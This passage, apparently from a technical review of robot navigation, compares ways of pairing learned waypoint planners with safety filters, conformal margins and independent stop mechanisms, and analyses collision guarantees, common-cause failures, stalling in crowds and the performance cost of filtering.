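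Kim and colleagues also warn that CARE may be unable to fully correct a bad path, such as one that heads directly toward an obstacle. Judging from the force equation, this can happen, for example, when the selected waypoint lies directly beyond the obstacle. The force on the waypoint then points straight ahead, so the program doesn't rotate the trajectory.

### SemGeoNav: measured depth instead of estimated depth

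*SemGeoNav* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses measured depth readings on a four-legged robot. A diffusion model similar to NoMaD proposes several trajectories from the colour images. The program then estimates the time to contact by dividing the distance to the nearest surfaces ahead by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. If the distance is 1.2 metres and falls by 4 centimetres in a tenth of a second, contact is three seconds away. When the time or the distance drops below a limit, the program suppresses motion in that direction. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the trajectories to keep them away from obstacle points and picks the one with the lowest objective value.

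The robot had to reach a goal 11 metres away. The fourth column gives results for a ViNT model retrained on data from the same robot.

| Success rate | ViNT | NoMaD | ViNT, retrained | SemGeoNav |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle (20 runs) | 85% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| One obstacle (10 runs) | 90% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Several obstacles (10 runs) | 40% | 0% | 50% | 80% |

The fairest comparison is with the retrained ViNT, because SemGeoNav's own model also learned from this robot's data. With several obstacles, SemGeoNav succeeded eight times and the retrained ViNT five, a difference that could be due to chance. The robot succeeded in four of ten runs when a potential field, the method that CARE is based on, replaced SemGeoNav's geometric planner.

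SemGeoNav does not guarantee that the robot avoids the obstacles it detects. Its optimiser penalises collisions, and the program smooths the chosen waypoint afterwards without checking it again. The program also discards invalid depth readings, so a surface that returns no reading counts as free space. Liu and colleagues list matching the scale of the waypoints to the depth readings as future work, so the program may have miscalculated some of the distances between the two.

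### Filters and margins that allow for imperfect sensing

CARE and SemGeoNav have no guarantees for obstacles they fail to detect. Other methods do have guarantees under imperfect sensing, but these vary widely in strength.

**Perception-aware filters** allow for a limited sensing range. A control barrier function filter normally needs the value of its barrier function h, which measures how far the robot is from danger, everywhere. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, multiply the filter's constraint by a gate γ:

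γ(h)·(ḣ + α(h)) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α(h) is the fastest decrease the filter allows, which shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. The gate is 1 close to an obstacle and falls smoothly to 0 at the limit of the sensing range, where the constraint has no effect. Smaili and Berkane prove that a robot that starts in the safe set stays there.

The proof requires the correct value of h within the sensing range. It therefore covers an obstacle that is still too far away to detect, but not a nearby glass door that the lidar misses. The proof also places no limit on the size of the commands, so the constraint must take effect early enough for a real robot to brake to a stop.

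**Conformal prediction** uses past errors to choose a margin for future ones. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, apply it to a trained network that draws boxes around furniture:

1. They collect a set of rooms, for example 400, in which they know where all the furniture is, and run the network from many viewpoints in each.
2. For each room, they find the smallest margin that makes the enlarged boxes cover all the furniture from every viewpoint.
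3. They sort the 400 margins and choose one large enough for the desired share of rooms. For 85%, the basic formula gives the 341st smallest.
4. On the robot, the program enlarges every box by this margin.

The enlarged boxes are guaranteed to cover all the furniture in a new room of the same kind with a probability of at least 85%. Dixit and colleagues use a slightly stricter margin to be 99% confident that their particular sample of rooms supports this guarantee. Combined with a local planner that always keeps a fallback, the guarantee limits the share of rooms in which the robot collides to 15%.

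In the experiments the margin was 73 centimetres, which would block most doorways. The program recovers some of this space by combining views, counting a spot as occupied only if it falls inside an enlarged box in every view so far. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the margin covers all the viewpoints in a room at once.

Dixit and colleagues tested a four-legged robot among chairs in 30 arrangements. It stayed safe in 90% of them, consistent with the guaranteed 85%. When they calibrated the margin on the average viewpoint instead of the worst one, the margin was only 2 centimetres and the robot hit a chair in half of the trials. Calibrating on the average viewpoint can fail because changing the margin also changes the robot's route, and therefore the viewpoints from which it sees the chairs.

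An 85% guarantee still permits a collision in 15 rooms out of 100. Limiting failures to one room in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration rooms, because with fewer the formula returns an infinite margin.

The bound is no longer guaranteed when the new room differs in kind from the calibration rooms. It requires the old and new data to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that real deployments rarely preserve this property. A margin calibrated on rooms full of chairs is not guaranteed to hold in a lobby with glass walls. The guarantee of Dixit and colleagues also assumes that nothing in the room moves.

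For moving obstacles, the margin must also cover prediction errors. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) describes a planner for a robot that balances on a ball. The planner predicts where each obstacle will be at every step of its plan, then enlarges the obstacle by a radius chosen so that the true position lies within that distance of the predicted one with a chosen probability. Prediction errors grow with time, because a person can turn or change speed, so later steps need a larger radius.

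**Adaptive conformal methods** adjust the margin while the robot is running. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, use one to correct a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter. After each step, the program checks whether its last safety estimate was too optimistic by more than the current margin, and updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ·(α − err_t)

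The user chooses the target error rate α and the step size λ. err_t is 1 if the margin was too small and 0 otherwise. After an error, α_t falls, which makes the next margin larger.

This method doesn't need exchangeable data, but it controls only the average error rate over a long run. With α = 0.2, λ = 0.05 and α_t starting at 0.2, the average over T steps can differ from the target by up to 17/T. The margin might therefore fail in as many as 37% of the first 100 steps, and in 21.7% of the first 1,000. These failures could all happen in a row, in the same crowded doorway. An error means that the learned safety estimate was wrong, not that the robot collided. Huriot and colleagues accordingly call the guarantee soft. *CoCoNav* (2026) applies a similar method to predictions of how people in a crowd will move, and its bound is also a long-run average.

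The adaptive margin did help in simulation. A car with a fixed threshold spent 140 of every 1,000 steps in states that the learned filter rated unsafe, compared with 20 for the strictest adaptive version. But the filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached per run, from 5.9 without a filter to 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with the strictest adaptive version.

### When one fault defeats both layers

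Engineers often justify a two-layer design by multiplying two small probabilities. Suppose the learned planner outputs a dangerous waypoint once in 1,000 decisions, and the collision check misses a dangerous motion once in 1,000. If the errors are independent, they happen together once in a million decisions.

A **common-cause failure** is one fault that defeats both layers at once. Let p be the rate of dangerous waypoints, m the rate at which the check misses for reasons of its own, and β the share of dangerous waypoints whose cause also defeats the check. The combined rate is then

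p·[β + (1 − β)·m]

With p and m at 0.001 and β at an assumed 5%, this gives 0.001 × 0.05095, or about 51 in a million, which is 51 times the rate for independent errors. A delivery robot that receives a waypoint every two seconds makes 1,800 decisions an hour. With the shared cause, it would carry out a dangerous waypoint about once in 11 hours of driving, compared with about once in 556 hours if the errors were independent.

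A more accurate check hardly helps. If m falls to one in 10,000, the combined rate falls from 51 to 50 in a million. Halving β instead lowers it to 26. In this example, the shared cause contributes more than the check's own errors once β exceeds about 0.1%, so even a small amount of dependence makes the calculation unreliable.

Checking ten times a second doesn't solve the problem either. Random noise may spoil one scan and not the next, but a pane of glass is always transparent, so every check on the way to it can fail for the same reason.

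In CARE, the navigation model and the depth network share a source of error because both receive the same camera image. If glare hides a box, the model may plan a path through it and the depth network may leave it off the map. In the modular system that Gervet and colleagues tested in real homes, the exploration network and the conventional route planner used the same map.

Separate sensors can also fail for the same reason. A learned planner that uses a camera may place a waypoint in a corridor behind a glass wall, while the lidar misses the wall because its beam passes through the glass.

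To estimate how often both layers fail together, an engineer has to measure how often the check fails when the waypoint is dangerous, not how often it fails overall. One way is to collect cases where the learned planner chooses a dangerous waypoint, recreate the same lighting, surfaces and sensor faults, and count how many of the resulting motions the check allows.

### Separate sensors and separate hardware

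The most direct way to reduce β is to add a sensor that works on a different physical principle, such as an ultrasonic sensor, because glass reflects sound. *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation* also lists polarisation and thermal cameras, but notes that such sensors add cost and complexity, and that many are too slow or give too few readings for navigation. *Real-Time Glass Detection and Reprojection using Sensor Fusion Onboard Aerial Robots* (2025) describes using a depth camera to find a window frame and an ultrasonic sensor to confirm that it holds a pane. This works for framed windows but isn't a general solution for free-standing glass.

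The program also needs a cautious rule for combining the readings, such as the one from Canh and colleagues, which treats a cell as free only if every source indicates that it is. Under a majority vote, two light-based sensors that miss a glass door would outweigh the ultrasonic sensor that detects it. With the cautious rule, a false obstacle reading from any one sensor can block the way.

Makers of driverless industrial trucks separate the whole safety function from navigation. The international safety standard for these trucks, ISO 3691-4, requires them to detect people in their path, and manufacturers commonly use a safety-rated laser scanner for this. The scanner monitors a zone ahead of the truck, called the protective field, and triggers a stop if anything enters it. It continuously tests itself for faults, and its stop signal does not depend on the navigation software. The field must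 be at least as long as the truck's stopping distance, so trucks use longer fields at higher speeds.

A safety-rated scanner protects against a wrong waypoint, an error in the obstacle map and a crash of the navigation program. But it typically scans a single horizontal plane with laser light, so it can miss a table top, a staircase going down or a glass wall.

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the software version of this separation. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts: an unverified complex controller, a verified safety controller, and a verified decision module that switches between them. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the decision module can test what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more cycle and the safety controller then took over. This is the same reasoning as in the induction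 argument, with the safety controller as the fallback.

The safety controller doesn't always have to be proven safe in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) instead check its planned commands during operation, and prove that this keeps the system safe even if both controllers sometimes produce unsafe commands. In one of their case studies, neural networks fly groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions.

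Parts that a diagram shows as separate boxes may still depend on the same components. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that engineers must examine the sensors, power supplies, processors, communication links, timing and memory that the parts share. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes the safety controller or the decision module, leaving the machine unprotected. On a wheeled robot, engineers can run the safety program on its own small computer and design the brakes to engage whenever that computer's signal stops. This remedy doesn't work for a drone, which has no equally simple way to stop safely.

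ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, covers this kind of design in aviation. It sets out an architecture for run-time assurance, in which monitoring during operation replaces some of the evidence otherwise required at the design stage. The complex function need not have been developed to aerospace standards, but the components that monitor and replace it must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment.

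For a ground robot, the same rule would apply to everything the collision check relies on, including the sensors and the software that builds the obstacle map. CARE's depth network would then be part of the safety function, and engineers would need as thorough a justification for trusting it as for trusting the brakes.

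## When the layers disagree: detours, stalls and lost performance

The guarantees described so far cover **safety** (nothing forbidden ever happens) but not **progress** (the robot eventually reaches its goal). A delivery robot that never leaves the mail room satisfies all of them. When the learned planner outputs a waypoint that the robot can't safely reach, the local planner can take a long detour or stop for good without violating any guarantee. Its corrections can also leave the robot in a place where the learned planner works badly.

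### Waypoints that the robot can't drive straight to

When a waypoint lies inside an obstacle, a robot using the dynamic window approach slows down and then stops short or turns aside. Other programs first move the waypoint to the nearest free point on the map, which can send the robot into the wrong room. Suppose the waypoint is 12 centimetres into a 20-centimetre-thick wall, measured from the robot's side, and the local planner enlarges the wall by 40 centimetres on each side. The nearest free point is then 52 centimetres away on the robot's side and 48 on the far side, so the program picks the one in the next room. A better rule accepts only free points that the robot can reach by a short route.

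If a waypoint is behind a wall, a local planner that searches its whole map for a route may drive the robot 15 metres through two doors to reach a point 3 metres away. This detour is correct if the goal is in the next room, but it wastes time if the waypoint is there only because of a scale error. A local planner that compares short motions drives the robot up to the wall and stops at the point closest to the waypoint.

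A learned planner can hold up the robot by alternating its waypoints between two sides of an obstacle. Suppose a trolley stands four metres ahead, and the planner places one waypoint to its left and the next to its right, although either side would work. The robot drives at 1 metre per second, 20 degrees to the left for two seconds and then 20 degrees to the right for another two. The sideways movements cancel, so the robot heads back to its original line and has to brake in front of the trolley. Models that start from random numbers, such as NoMaD, can alternate like this. A simple fix is to keep to one side until it is blocked or the other is clearly better.

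### The U-shaped obstacle, step by step

Suppose the delivery robot comes to an alcove formed by three partitions. After the local planner enlarges them, each partition is 1 metre thick, and the robot's centre can move in a space 2 metres wide and 2 metres deep. The learned planner keeps sending the same waypoint, 5 metres straight ahead of the entrance and beyond the back partition. The local planner picks whichever short motion ends closest to the waypoint.

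1. At the entrance, the robot is 5 metres from the waypoint. Driving straight in reduces the distance, so it drives in.
2. After 2 metres it reaches the back partition, 3 metres from the waypoint. The collision check rejects every motion that goes further forward.
3. Moving sideways into a corner would put the robot 3.16 metres from the waypoint, and backing up by a metre would put it 4 metres away. Both score worse than standing still.
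4. The robot stops. The next scan shows the same partitions and the next waypoint is the same, so the scores don't change and the robot stays where it is.

The robot is in a local minimum, the same kind of trap that affects potential fields. The way out takes it further from the waypoint before it gets closer:

| Distance driven from the back partition | Position | Distance to the waypoint |
|---|---|---|
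| 0 m | Back of the alcove | 3.00 m |
| 2.24 m | Front end of the left partition, inside | 5.10 m |
| 3.24 m | Front end of the left partition, outside | 5.39 m |
| 6.00 m | Alongside the alcove | 3.00 m |

A plan therefore has to cover more than 6 metres before it ends closer to the waypoint than the robot already is. At 1 metre per second, a planner with a two-second horizon never finds such a plan. Model predictive control that adds up the distance to the waypoint at every step needs an even longer horizon, because the total includes the steps where the detour takes the robot farther away.

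The learned planner could free the robot by placing waypoints back at the entrance, to the left of the alcove and beyond it. The robot would get steadily closer to each. The planner would need some memory of the alcove, which LB-WayPtNav, for example, doesn't have. WayFinder calls its language model when the drone has made too little progress, and much of its gain in the dense simulated city probably comes from situations like this one. A conventional route search also works if the map shows both the alcove and the free floor outside it.

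### Unwanted equilibria in safety filters

Even an obstacle with no hollow in it can trap a robot whose commands pass through a control barrier function filter. Suppose the robot can move in any direction, and the layer above always sends it straight towards a waypoint behind a long, flat cabinet. At the edge of the safe set, the filter removes the part of the command that points into the cabinet and leaves the sideways part. The robot slides along the cabinet until it is directly opposite the waypoint. There the whole command points into the cabinet, and the closest permitted command is to stand still.

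Such a resting point is called an equilibrium, and this one is stable. If someone pushes the robot half a metre to the side, the command gains a sideways component that drives the robot back. In front of a round pillar, the same push would send the robot around the pillar and free it.

In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) analysed controllers that combine a barrier function with a control Lyapunov function, a measure of remaining error that the controller tries to reduce. They showed that the combination can create equilibria (resting points) away from the goal, particularly at the edge of the unsafe region, and worked out when these are stable. Such equilibria can occur with a single convex obstacle and very simple equations of motion. They also proposed an extended controller that avoids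 the equilibria on the boundary.

Later work shows that these points are hard to remove in general. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible equilibria for a broad class of systems. Its controller eliminates every unwanted one in the interior of the safe set, but only some of those on the boundary. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) notes that another remedy modifies the safety constraints, so the system could leave the safe set if it gets stuck on the boundary. It also notes that stable equilibria close to the unsafe region lead designers towards very large margins. With a larger margin, the robot stops further from the cabinet but still doesn't get around it.

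### Filters for safety and progress

An engineer can also build a filter that enforces progress. Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, use the reachability calculation for both purposes (liveness is another word for progress). For progress, l(x) is the distance to the target instead of the distance to an obstacle, and the value becomes

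V(x, t) = max_d min_u min_τ l(x(τ))

where τ runs from the present time t to a deadline. V is now the closest the robot can get to the target before the deadline, again under the worst disturbances. As long as V is zero or negative, the robot can still arrive in time. The filter passes the learned planner's commands until arrival is only just possible, and then steers to the target itself.

Suppose the delivery robot must follow a 40-metre route to the printer room within 60 seconds. At 1 metre per second, the robot has 20 seconds to spare. The learned planner can use those seconds for detours, but once they are gone, the filter overrides every command that would waste more time.

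The calculation needs a target, a complete map of the route and limits on what can block it. A robot exploring an unfamiliar building has none of these. The two filters can also conflict. If someone stands in the only doorway until the deadline, no command satisfies both, so the engineer has to decide in advance which requirement to relax, and for a robot among people it should be the deadline.

### The freezing robot problem

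People can block a robot even when there is enough room for it to pass. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the **freezing robot problem**, in which the planner classifies every forward path as unsafe once the crowd is complex enough, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres.

This happens because the passive safety condition limits the delivery robot's speed near people. It may drive at 1 metre per second when the nearest person is 2.5 metres away, but at only 0.11 metres per second when the distance is 0.5 metres. At 0.3 metres it must stand still, and in a busy lobby someone is nearly always that close.

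One explanation for freezing is that the predictions are too cautious. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) describes an "uncertainty explosion", in which the areas that people might move into combine to cover all the free floor. It also repeats an argument from earlier work that even perfect prediction of each person's path isn't enough to prevent freezing. Suppose two people walk side by side towards the robot and fill the corridor. If the planner treats their paths as fixed, it finds no gap, even though one of them would probably drop behind the other to let the robot pass. To find that gap, the planner needs a model of how people and robots make room for each other. *TASC* (2026) still gives the lack of such a model as the reason robots freeze.

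However, a model of cooperation assumes that people will make room, and someone looking at a phone may not. If the collision check relies on that assumption, the guarantee no longer holds. It is safer for the planner to use the model to choose between routes, while the collision check still allows for people who don't cooperate. The robot can then creep forward slowly enough that it can still stop, giving people a chance to step aside.

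*Frozone* (2020) tries to reduce freezing without assuming any cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre. Its definition of freezing includes oscillating without making progress.

*HiCrowd* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) places a learned planner above model predictive control. The planner outputs a "follow point" that leads the robot in behind a group of people already moving in the direction it needs to go. During training, the planner earns a reward when the robot matches a nearby group's speed and direction. In tests with recorded and simulated crowds, the robot froze less and reached its goal more often than with the other methods tested, which included the same controller heading straight for the goal. It also drove through crowds at a museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka without retraining.

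Zhu and colleagues measure freezing as the share of time steps in which the robot's speed is zero, which misses oscillation. Their controller's cost function also includes closeness to people. A person exactly at the collision distance adds 1 to the cost of a plan's first step, and passing one metre closer to the follow point subtracts 1. The controller can therefore accept being closer to people in exchange for progress, so some of the reduction in freezing may come from taking more risk. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) cautions that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to denser crowds.

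The upper layer can also keep the robot out of crowds, where avoidance manoeuvres would slow it down. In *Congestion-Aware Robot Tour Planning in Crowded Environments*, Bernagozzi, Street and colleagues (2026) describe a program that learns how people usually move through a building, predicts where those in view will go and uses both to plan the robot's tour. It replans when new people appear. They tested it on recorded data from a shopping mall and in a simulated museum. This approach does not reduce safety, because it leaves the collision check unchanged, but it only helps if there is a quieter route or time of day.

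### When corrections lead to worse waypoints

Suppose the delivery robot's model learned from recorded drives along the middle of corridors. To avoid a trolley, the safety filter steers the robot up against a wall, which fills half the camera image. The recordings contain few images like this, so the model's next waypoint is less reliable and may need another correction. Researchers call such a situation **out of distribution**, meaning that it is unlike those in the training data.

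Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, using a robot arm controlled by a diffusion policy, which generates short sequences of actions the way NoMaD generates waypoints. They compared a control barrier function filter, which pushes the arm off its path, with their own filter, PACS, which only slows or stops the arm along the path the policy has chosen. PACS follows the induction argument, with braking along the path as its fallback manoeuvre.

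| Filter | Success in three simulated tasks | Success in sorting real blocks beside a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 77% |
| Control barrier function | 4% | 43% |
| PACS | 69% | 80% |

The simulated figures average 100 runs per task, and the real ones come from 30 runs per filter. Across all the real tasks, the unfiltered policies succeeded in 79% of runs but violated a safety limit in every run. With PACS, they succeeded in 80% and never violated a limit. Braking therefore made the arm safe without measurably reducing its success rate. The recorded paths support the explanation. They show that the barrier filter often pushed the arm into regions that the training data didn't cover, and the policy struggled to recover.

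PACS needs a policy that still works when the robot is slowed down. Römer and colleagues gave theirs no direct information about speed, so its input is the same whether the arm is moving through a position or stationary there. The method is also designed for obstacles that eventually move away, such as a person's hand. Because the robot only brakes along its path, it will stay stopped indefinitely if a box blocks the way.

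*PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026) applies the same principle to a simulated car. Its filter keeps the learned planner's steering and changes only the speed. In the 68 traffic scenarios from a standard benchmark where the unfiltered planner crashed, PC-Diffuser crashed 10.29% of the time. A model predictive controller with barrier constraints, which could also change the steering, crashed 79.29% of the time. In one example, this controller avoided oncoming cars by swerving into their lane.

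The unfiltered planner has a 100% crash rate by construction, so the comparison with the other filters is more informative. The system also raised the overall driving score on two broader test sets, from 0.83 to 0.88 and from 0.69 to 0.78. The proof is weaker than these results because it assumes that the car has unlimited braking and can drop to zero speed at any step.

### The argument that a filter need cost nothing

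In theory, a filter that intervenes only at the boundary of the safe set does not reduce performance, because it changes only runs that would otherwise have ended in a crash. The results for PACS come close to this, but the argument depends on four premises, each of which can fail.

First, the filter needs the exact location of the boundary. Real filters add a margin for their own errors, so they intervene early. This made Lin and colleagues' quadruped filter too cautious for narrow corridors.

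Second, the collision must really have been about to happen. The filter's boundary allows for the worst case, such as a person who suddenly walks straight at the robot. Most people don't do this, so many of the robot's stops delay it without preventing a collision.

The third premise is that the filter can act at the last moment. Borquez (2026), in *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion*, tested this with a simulated car that drives at a constant 0.3 metres per second and can only steer. The program updates the steering at fixed intervals, and between updates the car can cross the boundary into a state from which it can't avoid a collision. With intervals from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds, a filter that acted only at the exact boundary kept the car safe in 5 to 11 of 100 runs. Borquez calculated every state from which the car could cross the boundary within one interval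 and made the filter act there, which kept the car safe in 67 to 86 runs. The simulation had perfect position estimates and an exact model of the car, so a real robot would need to act even earlier.

Finally, the learned planner must work as well after a correction as before it. It can fail badly at this, as in the simulated arm tasks, where the success rate with the barrier filter was 4%.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, prove a limit on the lost performance:

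J_filtered ≥ J − (√2·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²)·√δ

J is the learned policy's expected total reward, discounted by a factor γ at each step. The number ε is an upper limit on how much better or worse a single action can be than the policy's usual behaviour, and δ is an upper limit on how far the filter shifts the policy's choice of actions. If the filter changes nothing, δ and the loss are both zero. But with γ = 0.99, a common setting, the factor in front of ε·√δ is about 14,000. Even small corrections then make the bound too loose to rule out a large loss, so engineers have to measure the actual loss.

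### Feedback, alternatives and joint training

A learned planner may resend an unreachable waypoint if it receives no feedback that the waypoint was unreachable. The simplest remedy is for the local planner to report the failure, preferably with a reason such as "inside an obstacle" or "no route found".

Liu, Feng and colleagues built this feedback into a robot for crowded corridors (*Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints*, 2025). A neural network chooses one of 81 points around the robot as its next local goal. A search program looks for a path to that point, and model predictive control turns the path into a motion that keeps the robot away from people and walls. If either step fails, the system reduces that point's probability to almost zero and the network chooses again. If no point works within a set number of attempts, the robot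 brakes.

In 500 simulated tests, the robot succeeded in 99.4% of runs and took 16.6 seconds on average when the learned planner supplied its local goals. When a conventional route search supplied the goals to the same controller, the robot succeeded in 83% of runs and took 11.4 seconds. Runs with the learned planner took about 46% longer, mainly because it led the robot around busy areas. The robot came too close to people 23 times with the learned planner, compared with 1,169 times with the route search.

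In tests on a real robot, Liu and colleagues report 84% success and collisions in the other 16%. They attribute the decline mainly to the perception system, and caution that the real trials, 20 per method, are not strictly rigorous. Their controller also doesn't account for uncertainty about where people will go, so it can pass them with almost no room for error.

**Offering several candidates** helps when the preferred plan is blocked. Jun and Joa tested this in a simulated car park, where a learned policy proposes four plans, each leading to a different parking space. Their filter looks for the trajectory x that minimises

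−log Σ_m α_m·N(x; μ_m, Σ_m)

among those that satisfy the collision constraints. Each term in the sum is a bell-shaped hill centred on one proposed plan μ_m. Its height depends partly on the policy's preference α_m, and its width on Σ_m. The filter looks for the highest permitted point in this landscape. If a wall covers the highest hill, a point on another hill becomes the best choice, without a separate rule for switching.

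They compared this with a filter that receives only the preferred plan and another that corrects each plan separately before choosing one. The table gives successes out of 50 for planning horizons of one and two seconds.

| What the filter receives | Wall blocks the preferred side: 1 s / 2 s | Open layout: 1 s / 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred plan | 0 / 0 | 0 / 50 |
| Four plans, corrected separately | 0 / 0 | 0 / 17 |
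| Four plans, considered together | 48 / 50 | 50 / 49 |

None of the filters allowed a collision, but with only the preferred plan, the car stopped near the wall and stayed there. In the blocked layout, considering the plans together took about 80 milliseconds of computing time per step, compared with 237 for correcting them separately.

The test was easier than a delivery task because reaching any of the four spaces counted as a success. A robot taking a parcel to the printer room has only one acceptable destination, so its candidates would have to be different routes to that room. The simulated car could also change speed instantly, which made stopping easy. Jun and Joa don't guarantee that the filter will always find a permitted trajectory in the next step, so the robot would still need a stored fallback.

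When the planner is trained with the filter in place, its training data includes the situations that the filter's corrections create. Liu and colleagues trained their network this way, running the path search and the controller in every simulated episode. At first the network often chose goals inside obstacles, so the controller found no solution and the episode timed out. Penalising these choices didn't solve the problem, and training succeeded only once the program excluded unreachable points.

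The diffusion planner of Ku and Lyu adapts to corrections without retraining. It builds a trajectory by removing noise in several steps, and the filter corrects the trajectory after each step, so later steps can adjust to the correction. When the filter corrected only the finished trajectory, the crash rate on the difficult scenarios rose from 10.29% to 16.91%. Correcting after every step slowed planning to two plans per second, a fifth of the speed without a filter. With a single correction, planning took 1.5 times as long as without a filter.

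After joint training, a network that has adapted to one filter's behavior may make less progress with another. It may also come to rely on the filter, as WayFinder's small network may rely on its hand-written stopping rule. An engineer can still replace either layer without losing safety, as long as the collision check stays valid.

### Settings that trade progress against safety

A wide margin around obstacles protects against errors but lengthens routes and blocks doorways. CARE's detours, for example, made runs up to 24% longer. *Reinforcement-Adaptive Visibility-Graph Planning for Robust Humanoid Navigation* (Singal, 2026) used a neural network to adjust the margin around each obstacle while a simulated robot was moving. A conventional program found the shortest route around the enlarged obstacles, and model predictive control kept the robot on it. The table gives averages over 100 runs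 with a control delay of 0.06 seconds.

| Method | Path length | Time | Deepest intrusion into an obstacle zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed margin | 11.25 m | 12.32 s | 12.8 cm |
| Learned margins | 9.33 m | 11.58 s | 3 cm |
| End-to-end policy | 9.80 m | 12.21 s | 0 cm |

The learned margins beat the fixed one on every measure, so a better-placed margin can improve both safety and progress. The end-to-end policy was slightly slower but never entered the obstacle zones. On a real robot, the local planner should still enforce a fixed minimum margin.

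Engineers can also choose which obstacles the constraints apply to. When Ku and Lyu applied theirs to every nearby vehicle instead of only those predicted to come close, the driving score on the difficult scenarios fell from 0.59 to 0.47 and the crash rate didn't improve.

Halving the delivery robot's speed to 0.5 metres per second reduces the distance it must keep from an approaching person from 2.5 metres to 1.3. The slower robot takes 80 seconds instead of 40 to drive down an empty 40-metre corridor, but it can keep its speed in places where the faster one would have to slow down. A speed limit that depends on the measured clearance keeps most of the benefits of both speeds.

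In the open car park, doubling the planning horizon from one second to two raised the preferred-plan filter's successes from 0 to 50. With the wall in place, it made no difference. A longer horizon takes more computing time and relies on less certain predictions. The sensors also limit the horizon, because the robot can't count on floor it hasn't measured.

Borquez's experiment shows the danger of a filter acting too late. Acting earlier requires more free space, so the engineer should base the extra distance on the update interval and the reaction time. Sudden switching between two controllers causes jerky motion, as Borquez and colleagues point out, and a filter that corrects gradually avoids this.

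If the collision check can veto any motion, its false alarms stop the robot. This often happens off-road, where a conventional obstacle map may show tall grass as solid. *Hybrid Imitative Planning with Geometric and Predictive Costs in Offroad Environments* describes a planner that scores each route by adding a conventional obstacle cost to a learned estimate of where the robot can drive, then picks the route with the best total. In simulation, the obstacle cost often prevented catastrophic errors, but it couldn't prevent all of them because a good enough learned score can outweigh it.

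An engineer could instead keep the veto and let a trained model remove grass from the obstacle map. The robot could then cross a meadow, but the model would become part of the safety function, because the robot might drive into a fence post that the model mistook for grass.

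## Waypoints that are free of obstacles and still wrong

A robot that mistakes tall grass for an obstacle only loses time. The opposite mistake is harder to catch. The map correctly shows free floor, every motion across it passes the collision check, and the robot still shouldn't go there. For the delivery robot, such errors are of four kinds:

- **Wrong destination.** The learned planner leads the robot to the copy room instead of the printer room. The local planner detects an open doorway, drives through it and stops at the last waypoint.
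- **Non-geometric hazard.** This is a danger that does not appear as an occupied region in the obstacle map. If a cleaner has just mopped the corridor, the lidar measures the same flat floor as before, and the local planner drives across it at normal speed.
- **Broken rule or social norm.** Someone closes off a corridor with two cones, leaving a gap of 1.5 metres between them. The local planner detects two small obstacles. The robot needs only 80 centimetres, including its margins, so it drives through the gap.
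- **Harmful purpose.** A robot can block an emergency exit without touching anyone, and the local planner handles this like any other stop on free floor.

The map is already right in these four cases, so a better lidar would not fix the waypoints. A glass door missing from the map is a different problem, which another sensor can solve.

### Stopping at the wrong door

Image-based models, which follow a chain of stored camera images to a goal, can stop early because one place looks like another. Guerrier and colleagues tested five of them: GNM, ViNT, NoMaD, NaviBridger (a relative of NoMaD that starts from a learned guess instead of random numbers) and CrossFormer (one network for many types of robot). They ran the models on Bunker, a tracked robot that had no collision avoidance, and Spot, a four-legged robot with a built-in controller that prevents collisions whatever the model outputs.

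The five routes differed in length and difficulty:

| Route | Robot | Length | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Bunker | 3.7 m | None, a straight line to a cardboard box |
| Office loop | Bunker | 28.0 m | Desks, chairs and drawers |
| Snowy car park | Bunker | 19.0 m | Unlike the training data |
| Stairs | Spot | 6.2 m | Two identical staircases |
| Doorway | Spot | 20.1 m | Two other open doors before the right one |

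On Bunker, collisions ended nine of NaviBridger's ten office runs, five of GNM's, two of NoMaD's and one of ViNT's. The robot hit door frames, desks, chairs and pillars. Even in the short corridor, NoMaD and CrossFormer each collided in all three runs and NaviBridger in two of three, while GNM and ViNT had no collisions.

Spot's controller took care of collisions, which left the models' errors about where they were. In the doorway test, the robot had to leave through one door and enter the third door on the left:

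| Model | Runs | Runs in which the model declared arrival | Average distance from the goal at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 3 | 2 | 0.9 m |
| ViNT | 5 | 2 | 3.1 m |
| NoMaD | 5 | 5 | 8.0 m |
| NaviBridger | 5 | 3 | 11.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 5 | 5 | 10.6 m |

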